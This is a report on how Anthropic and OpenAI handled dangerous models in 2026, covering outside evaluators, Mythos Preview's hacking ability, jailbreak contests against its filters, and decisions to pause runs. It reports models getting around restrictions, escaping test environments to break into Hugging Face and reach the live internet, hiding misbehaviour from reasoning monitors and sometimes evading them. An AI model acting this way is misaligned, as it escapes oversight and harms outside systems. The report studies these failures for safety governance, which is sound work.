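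| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits on the work | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

METR's team of six has the broadest access. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the team can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

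METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company is unlikely to volunteer that kind of disagreement. But METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it concerned, so it could influence only later decisions. When Anthropic redacts evidence, as it did heavily in the separate assessment of research acceleration, METR has the right to disclose this and to state whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

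OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements and the choice of assessors but points out that the agreements do not meet that promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce also states that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will publish which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

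The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious of these limits, because the public has few other ways to learn how those models behave. The committee will see those results, so they could still affect a decision inside OpenAI.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions for its six-person team: whether training rewards attempts to undermine control, whether tests can elicit such attempts, whether they happen when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the project and that Apollo might be unable to reach a firm answer. Apollo could make this public because it had insisted on the right to explain the limits on its work.

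Even with better access, evaluators would still need settled methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because no such methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Unlike accountants, AI evaluators often have to invent the rules they check against. This concern applies less to safeguards that evaluators can attack directly, and such attacks have found vulnerabilities with little staff time. METR's *Updates* page reports that one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also found a number of vulnerabilities.

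Evaluators also have limited capacity. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it now has work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it depends on the companies for access to the models it assesses. It also had two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in one and probed its public systems in the other. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But an evaluator that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target, so a developer that plans to rely on one should allow time for it to strengthen its security before sharing more with it.

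## Claude Mythos Preview: a larger jump than the plans assumed

In early 2026 Anthropic trained a general-purpose model that turned out to be exceptionally good at attacking software. The company gave it only to organisations that could use it for defence. Nine weeks after announcing it, Anthropic released a somewhat stronger successor to the public with new filters.

### Six weeks of internal use

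Anthropic expected a strong model, and early signs during training suggested it would be one. The company held its 24-hour alignment review before staff got an early version on 24 February. But the early signs concerned general capabilities. The system card Anthropic published in April gives no forecast of hacking ability and describes the leap in that area as a finding from testing.

Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, was already good at finding software flaws. It had reported 112 in the Firefox browser, all of them real. But *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had a near-zero success rate at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to make software do something it should not. A planner extrapolating from Opus 4.6 would have expected the next model to find more flaws but still need an expert to turn them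 into attacks.

Mythos Preview could both find software flaws and write working attacks. In the weeks before the announcement, a small team at Anthropic used it to search real software for unknown flaws. It found thousands that it rated as serious, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Professional reviewers checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

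Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. People give a more capable model harder work, wider access and less supervision, so its rare mistakes can do more damage.

### Did Anthropic train it to hack?

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills, and attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders cannot check this because the system card describes the training data only in broad terms, such as public web pages, private datasets and text from other models, and does not list the tasks used in reinforcement learning.

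The word "explicitly" also leaves open the possibility that the model learned these skills indirectly. A model that learns to find and repair bugs learns much of what it needs to exploit them, and the public web contains much writing about security. When Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview flaws that were already public, it sometimes referred to published guides to exploiting them. Their statement is therefore best read as a claim about what Anthropic was aiming for, and it does not rule out that the model saw relevant material.

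Some indirect evidence supports the claim. If Anthropic had trained the model heavily on hacking, it would probably be much further ahead in hacking than in other areas. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into an index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On Anthropic's index of general capability, it was about five months ahead. The comparison is rough because the two indices use different tests and trend lines, but the cyber jump does not look out of proportion to the general one.

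If the account is right, a developer cannot work out which dangerous abilities to test for by looking at what it trained a model to do. In June Anthropic reported a similar surprise in biology. Its newest models outperformed specialised ones at predicting how genetic changes affect a virus used in gene therapy, a task it had not explicitly trained them to do.

### What the tests found

Some of Anthropic's older tests had become useless. In one, Mythos Preview solved all 35 hacking challenges on each of ten attempts. Anthropic therefore relied more on tests that use real software. Anthropic's June system card compares Mythos Preview with its successor, Mythos 5, and with Opus 4.8, a public model released after Mythos Preview.

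| Test, with safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces a known flaw from a description (1,507 tasks) | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Finds a way to crash open-source software (about 830 starting points) | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Gets beyond a crash to a more serious result in the same software | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% |
| Share of 16 stages completed towards a full exploit (41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser) | 40% | 69% | 78% |
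| Builds a working exploit for Firefox (250 attempts) | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.8 by 5 points in the first row and by 62 in the last. The first test may understate the difference, since Epoch AI suspects that the best models have effectively reached the test's maximum score.

The Firefox test gave each model 50 groups of known crashes in an old version of the browser and five attempts at each. It left out several of the defences that protect real users. When Anthropic first ran it on Mythos Preview, nearly every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla, the browser's developer, had already fixed. The test therefore shows how reliably the model can turn a promising flaw into an exploit, not that it could break into an up-to-date browser seven times out of ten.

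The best independent evidence is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

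The institute had given the model access to the network and told it to attack. The simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The model also failed at first to finish a simulated attack on an industrial control system. In the institute's later results, which Anthropic included in its June system card, Mythos Preview finished the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts and the company network simulation in six of ten. One likely reason for the improvement is that some of the first evaluations used a weaker internal version than the one Anthropic gave its partners, as Epoch AI points out.

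Three successes in only ten attempts are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six on the company network could be chance. No model had finished a newer simulation with basic defences such as antivirus software, though one reached step 21 of 23.

### Building exploits and finding flaws

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in building exploits. On its combined index, which mostly measures that skill, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three. Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated, noting that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests and was released without leading to a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used the weaker early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models were close to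 the maximum score.

It was less sure about finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws entering public records was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. More searching could explain this rise, because Anthropic was also offering its partners up to $100 million of free use. People who search several times as much code will find more flaws even with an older model.

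Mythos Preview found much less in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. It identified one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already scanned the code, which is among the most heavily audited in the world, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview worked better than they did. That may only mean that there was little left to find. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in this area lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious. Its skill with exploits helps because it can check a suspected flaw by trying to use it.

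The uncertainty about finding flaws barely weakens the case for withholding the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in May 2026, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, that the model's ability to assemble complete attacks had concerned them most. Even if public models could already find many flaws, attackers without expert help still could not exploit them, and Mythos Preview would have let them do so.

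### A decision outside the policy

On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and said it would not release it generally. Instead, it gave access for defensive work to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before other developers had similar models.

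The value of a head start depends on how quickly people repair the flaws the model finds. At the time of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Anthropic had discovered. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, when the company invited about 150 more organisations to join.

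A footnote in the April system card states that the decision to withhold the model did not result from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had taken effect five days earlier. That policy no longer listed cyber operations, so the card covers the model's cyber ability, the reason it was withheld, in a separate section outside the policy's risk assessment.

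Part of the explanation is that the policy treats catastrophes as the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs the world around $500 billion a year. A model that raised this by 1% would add about $5 billion of damage a year, but it might be spread over thousands of attacks, none of which would look like a catastrophe.

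Adding cyber operations to the list might not have been enough. Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance covers them in two tiers of risk. Models in the lower tier give meaningful help with known attack techniques but still need people to carry out large operations. Those in the upper tier run whole operations by themselves and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower tier, even though it was at least as capable as the model Anthropic had refused to release. The company added safeguards anyway because the test results were so strong.

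A list of thresholds can therefore include a dangerous ability but set the threshold too high, so that models become dangerous before they reach it. A model that cannot run a whole operation by itself is still dangerous if it can give thousands of people exploits they could not have written.

Anthropic's leaders used their own judgement instead. They could because researchers had spent weeks seeing what the model could do to real software, which gave them more information than the policy's thresholds did. The weakness of this approach is that nobody had defined when the restriction should end. In April Anthropic said that a wider release would need safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, but it did not say how well the safeguards had to work.

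The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic also missed the policy's 30-day deadline for discussing the risks of some internal models. Counting from 24 February, the deadline would have been 26 March, and the system card came 12 days later. Whether Anthropic was late depends on whether and when it judged the new model's risks to be significantly greater. The card describes the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which could support either conclusion. The post also argues that giving some outside customers early access may have counted as public deployment, in which case the discussion was due immediately.

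### Trying the safeguards on a weaker model

Anthropic could not put a filter on Mythos Preview because its partners needed the capabilities a filter would block. Instead, it chose partners carefully and monitored their use without blocking anything. It planned to introduce new safeguards for the public with an upcoming Opus model, which was weaker. Attackers who defeated a filter on that model would gain less, and Anthropic could learn from ordinary use which harmless requests the filter was blocking. OpenAI had prepared its biological safeguards similarly, by trying them on o3.

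The filter has two stages. A small detector screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and their combined results determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic had already built similar filters against biological weapons, which probably saved a lot of time. If it started on the cyber version only after staff began using Mythos Preview, the work took at most 15 weeks, about half the seven months or more it had spent on its ASL-3 protections.

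Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cyber misuse. By June, outsiders in a public competition were attacking a close copy of the new safeguards on Opus 4.8. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work, and found no universal jailbreak. Two attempts each succeeded on one of the simpler tasks. In a private competition against the version of the safeguards intended for the new model, none of 2,000 submissions succeeded.

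These are good results, but a determined attacker might still succeed. If people find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 330 hours or so. A team of ten could do that much work in a week. Real attackers might also be able to automate their attacks through direct access to the model, or rewind a conversation after a block, which participants could not do.

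The UK AI Security Institute did better in less time. Within hours, its testers got the new model to answer individual questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably a long one. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic expected the filter to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, and planned to fix any universal jailbreak that became public. It also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to help it notice attacks.

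A trial on a weaker model also leaves some questions open. The detector reads a particular model's internal activity, so Anthropic has to train a new one for each model. Attackers have less reason to spend weeks on a model that would be less useful to them. The private competition tested the right model, but with only a fiftieth as many attempts as the public one.

### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with the filters on. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights but no cyber filters, and went to the Project Glasswing partners. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

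When a filter is triggered, Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5, and the user is told. A false alarm therefore leads to a somewhat weaker answer rather than a refusal, which makes broad filters easier to justify. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions never triggered a filter. In one set of exploit-building tests, the filters flagged 407 of 410 sessions, but only after an average of 27 turns.

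The filters were broadest in biology and chemistry, where Opus 4.8 handled most requests. Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad safeguards so it could release the model sooner. It planned to let some biomedical researchers use the model without those safeguards.

This arrangement suits a developer that cannot predict what a training run will produce, because the developer can train one model, find out what it can do, and then decide who may use which abilities. But the separation exists only on Anthropic's own systems, so anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5.

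Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the public release came less than three months after Anthropic had found no existing safeguards sufficient. The filters improved in that time, but without a standard set in April, outsiders cannot tell how much the release reflected better filters and how much a greater willingness to accept risk. Three days after the release, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both configurations until July. In October Anthropic began offering three levels of access to verified security professionals, who previously had the same access as the public unless they were Glasswing partners.

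### The case for calling it good planning

On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison called the restriction necessary in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026), citing Anthropic's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare. On this view, a company plans well if it can respond to abilities it did not foresee. When the results came in, Anthropic had researchers looking for unexpected abilities, had filter technology it could adapt, and had not yet committed to a general release.

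That fairly describes how Anthropic handled misuse by the public, but not theft or internal use, because staff had been working with the model for six weeks and its weights had been worth stealing for at least that long. Anthropic also admitted that late in its evaluation it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model, and that it was not confident it had found them all.

The response also depended on executives who were willing to give up sales when no rule required it.

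## OpenAI in 2026: models more capable than their surroundings were built for

While Anthropic worried mainly about what outsiders might do with Mythos Preview, OpenAI's problems in the summer of 2026 began inside the company, where models got past restrictions that had contained earlier models.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry, a result the company announced in May. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

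In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's instructions called for a public submission, and after about an hour the model got past the restriction on outside access and posted one. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Earlier models had given up at this point, which made the restriction look stronger than it was.

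OpenAI had also designed many of its controls to judge one action at a time, but it found that a series of acceptable-looking steps could lead to something nobody would have approved. After pausing access, it built a monitor that follows the entire session and can interrupt it. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. This is modest evidence, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards around failures like these and a model may act differently in a replay. But OpenAI restored only limited access, and by 20 July OpenAI had seen several weeks of use without a serious circumvention.

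*OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a critical commentary, agrees that OpenAI was right to pause the model but argues that the central problem remains. It says that a model that keeps trying to get around restrictions should lose access permanently, as an employee would.

### What the Hugging Face test had assumed

On 20 July, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model and traced a much more serious failure to its own models. During tests of their hacking ability, the models had escaped their test environment and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

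The test plan relied on isolation. Staff wanted to measure the most the models could do, so they used versions that refused fewer cyber requests, without the filters that protect the public product. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" when it disclosed the incident. But the tests measured the same skills a model would need to get out, so OpenAI could not be sure the environment was strong enough until it knew the result.

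OpenAI did not run its monitors of written reasoning on these tests, though they could have added another layer of protection. It had concentrated monitoring on internal use and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Reviews before release would not have helped, because the research model that did most of the damage was never intended for release. That model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that also took part, so its size was not an obvious warning sign.

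OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

The choice of tasks also contributed. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' unauthorised messages to one another. Very hard tasks help testers find the limit of a model's ability, but they also give a persistent model a reason to look for other ways to get the answer. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is broken or impossible.

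OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw models reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, made repairs and resumed testing. The leaders handling that incident did not understand the significance of what the team had seen in May. The models broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

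OpenAI's summary says some early signals "should have triggered" an earlier response, while its full technical report says they "could have". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, another critical commentary, objects to the difference because only "should have" admits a mistake. In June, OpenAI had enough information to investigate further, but it had no clear rule for when such information should lead it to stop. It has since started writing clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who may stop or restart a run.

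### From a preliminary result to release

OpenAI was still repairing its research systems when it tested Astra in early August. On the evening of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. It based this conclusion on a few days of tests and on expert assessments.

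OpenAI announced this the next day. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted access to tools and better protection for the weights. Axios reported that OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release.

On 18 August OpenAI described these measures together with its response to the Hugging Face incident, though the two had different causes. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI had stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It had also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the start of that pause to late July, before Astra's results. The pause covered some of Astra's training, even though Astra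 had no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

That statement about Astra is accurate but narrow. According to Axios, another internal model from the same family gained unauthorised administrator access to OpenAI's own systems in a separate test on 19 July.

| Work that stopped | Reason | What OpenAI wanted before a restart | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use internet tools | Hugging Face incident | A safety check of each job, with new controls where needed | Gradual |
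| RL training on the latest models intended for release | Hugging Face incident | Stronger research systems that had withstood attacks by testers, and wider monitoring | After two weeks |
| Largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra | OpenAI cited both the incident and Astra's results | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | 28 August |
| Astra jobs that fell short of the new security requirements | Astra's results | A move to more secure systems | Gradual, with safety and alignment work first |

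After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring for all RL training and tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol could use tools. For Astra, it extended the requirement on 7 August to all use with tools, including everyday work by staff.

During the pause, OpenAI kept running smaller-scale training and tests, along with Astra jobs that already met the new requirements. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

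On 26 August OpenAI still described its largest run as on hold while it gathered evidence of alignment. Two days later it restarted the run, and later explained that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not publish the results of the smaller runs that were supposed to inform the decision, so outsiders cannot tell how convincing the evidence was. OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

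On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and said the safeguards were sufficient for release, although a new round of red-teaming was still under way. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after its first conclusion.

Most customers did not get Astra's full hacking ability. OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, then extend that access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate defensive work. The safeguards could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

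### Evidence for the Critical rating

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded much more often than Sol on this test while producing far less text. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

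Building exploits for known flaws would not by itself make a model Critical. Stronger evidence came from expert tests of Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

These published examples involve only a few systems, but the framework refers to "many". OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have extrapolated from a few impressive results. Extrapolation would be reasonable, because restricting some customers unnecessarily does less harm than giving attackers a very capable hacking tool.

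### Evidence for the safeguards

OpenAI published comparisons between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol before and at the release.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses cyber requests designed to defeat its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacks a decoy instead of solving a very hard hacking task | 56% | 0% |
| Tries to get around a warning or barrier during office work | 64% | 19% |
| Receives a flag for serious misbehaviour in simulated staff coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

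In the first row, Astra complied with 8.5% of the requests, compared with 41% for Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's fixed jailbreak tests, which cover cybersecurity, biology and violence. Other AI models write the requests, with instructions to defeat earlier OpenAI models. The tests leave out the classifiers that protect the public product, so they measure only the model's own refusals.

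Because the requests target earlier models, those models tend to do badly, and the comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement. Half the requests in each set come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use to create training data, which gives some protection against memorisation. If the 91.5% is an average over two equal halves, Astra must have refused at least 83% of these unfamiliar requests, even if it refused all the others. That would still be a large improvement on Sol's overall score.

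OpenAI developed the decoy test after the Hugging Face incident. It took the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and added a second way to get an answer, which required attacking something outside the model's assignment. Astra never attempted such an attack, and it solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. But the test had only two decoys. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that a lack of failures in tests like this does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

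The card included less reassuring results from the UK AI Security Institute, which simulated difficult hacking tests where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it.

Clear instructions are therefore an effective precaution that takes little effort, but they don't replace containment. At a rate of 0.4%, about 20 agents in a test of 5,000 would attack outside targets, and Kahn reports that thousands of agents got out of their environment in July. The true rate could be quite different, because Astra often suspected that the institute's environment was a simulation, and the institute could not tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

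OpenAI's new rules depend heavily on monitors that read a model's written reasoning, so the most worrying finding in the card is that Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Astra could also do much more without writing its reasoning down, and it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary text.

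OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it considered the model better aligned and therefore less likely to misbehave. Some of the evidence comes from monitors that read the model's reasoning. In the simulation of staff coding tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73. Part of that difference could be because Astra's misbehaviour is harder to see.

OpenAI warned that it would soon have much less confidence in its monitoring if future models continued this trend. It also found that Astra's ability to control its written reasoning had grown during RL. OpenAI published this six days after resuming the large RL run for future versions of Astra.

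### The September halt

On 20 September, just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a model in a training task reached a public chatbot on the live internet. The task was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". It had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed.

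OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools. It would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming. The pause lasted until 1 October.

These conditions were clearer than the ones for the largest run in August, because staff can check whether a particular gap is closed. OpenAI still decided for itself how much red-teaming was enough.

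In August OpenAI described new network controls, designed so that a single compromise would not allow a model to reach the internet. In September one gap in the network restrictions was enough to let a model do so. Kahn concludes that the August improvements were insufficient, which is fair as far as the network controls are concerned.

OpenAI did respond faster the second time. It stopped the first tests in July, about seven weeks after the first observed internet access in May. In September it published a report and paused its most advanced work within five days. The known harm was also much smaller, since the model sent queries to a chatbot and did not break into a company.

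The full extent is less certain. Transluce, one of the outside evaluators OpenAI later brought in, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about this when his article appeared.

By November, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI's position was that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Before starting a run, a developer that accepts this needs to have monitoring and a fast way to stop the model. OpenAI also expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

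### Did the framework work?

The rule that treated doubt as a reason to act seems to have made a difference with Astra. The company changed what staff could do with the model within a day of a preliminary result, even though it had a commercial reason to wait for a firmer answer. Confirmation took another 26 days. Without the rule, staff could have spent that time running Astra in less secure environments.

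In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the company's pause a positive sign. She argues that pacing means taking as long as needed to meet a reasonable safety standard. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra roughly fit this, because each job could resume when it met the new requirements.

But the framework did little to prevent the July break-in. OpenAI had rated Sol as High, a level that did not require safeguards during development, and the more damaging research model was never going to be released. OpenAI could therefore comply with this part of its framework while running both models with reduced protections and without monitoring their reasoning. As with Anthropic and Mythos Preview, the models became dangerous before reaching the level at which the policy required the relevant protection.

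The Hugging Face incident also helped OpenAI prepare for Astra, so the framework deserves less credit for the response than it might seem to. By 6 August OpenAI had spent more than two weeks isolating research jobs and expanding its monitoring. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Forlini reports. But according to the system card, OpenAI put strict controls on training and tests after the incident to fix the weaknesses the incident had exposed, then strengthened those controls further for Astra. If Astra's results had arrived in June, the framework would have required the same safeguards, but OpenAI would have had to start building many of them from scratch.

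Other pressures may also have contributed to the pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. But he considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. It is hard to know how OpenAI would apply the same rule when under less pressure.

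The framework helped most by making OpenAI act on an uncertain result about Astra. It failed mainly on timing, because it did not require protections during development until a model looked Critical. A model from Astra's family was already in testing on 19 July, 18 days before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical.

In September OpenAI stopped because an assumption in its safety case had turned out to be false, not because of a new capability result. A rule to stop when an assumption fails can cover dangers that no capability threshold describes, provided that staff write down their assumptions and check them throughout the run. For the July tests, the most important assumption would have been that models could not reach the internet, and one of OpenAI's own teams had seen evidence against it in late May.

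## Delaying a run: what it costs and what it buys

OpenAI stopped work in 2026 because of incidents, a worrying test result and a false assumption. In November Anthropic postponed a training run without any such trigger, to prepare better for it. The effect of a delay like this depends on which activity stops, because the others usually continue.

### Five kinds of delay

| What the company delays | Risk it reduces | Risk it leaves |
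|---|---|---|
| Starting pretraining | Theft, misuse and misbehaviour of the new model | The same risks from existing models, and research that will make the later run stronger |
| An RL run | Abilities and habits the run might add, and incidents during it | Theft or staff use of the model as it already is |
| Internal use | Misuse by staff, and damage the model could do to the company's systems | Theft, and incidents during training and tests |
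| Public release | Misuse by customers | Theft, staff use, and use of the model to build its successor |
| Use in capabilities research | A fast cycle in which each model helps to build the next | Theft, misuse by the public, and all other staff use |

A delay before pretraining prevents the most, but the company has only forecasts to show that it is needed.

A delay can end on a set date or when the company meets a condition, as annawang (2026) notes in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. Outsiders can easily check whether a date has passed, but the delay then ends even if nobody has fixed the problem. Tying the delay to a condition can address the problem directly, but someone has to judge whether the company has met it.

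Delays also let unused progress build up, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If training recipes improve threefold in a year, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 14% more out of the same chips. Someone could steal the unused improvements and apply them immediately. Larsen and colleagues still think a delay does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

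### Anthropic's decision of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time, and it wanted the extra weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

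Staff whom Anthropic is moving from capability teams will do much of the extra work. They will work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Customers can keep using the current Claude models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

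Amodei may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He did not say what progress would satisfy the company.

Anthropic's public roadmap gives 1 July 2027 as the due date for the general hardening of its internal systems. Suppose that a model's weights become especially worth stealing four months after pretraining starts, as in the first section's hypothetical run. A run that started in mid-November would reach that point in mid-March, about 15 weeks before the hardening is due. Starting six weeks later would still leave a gap of about nine weeks, though some security improvements will presumably be ready earlier.

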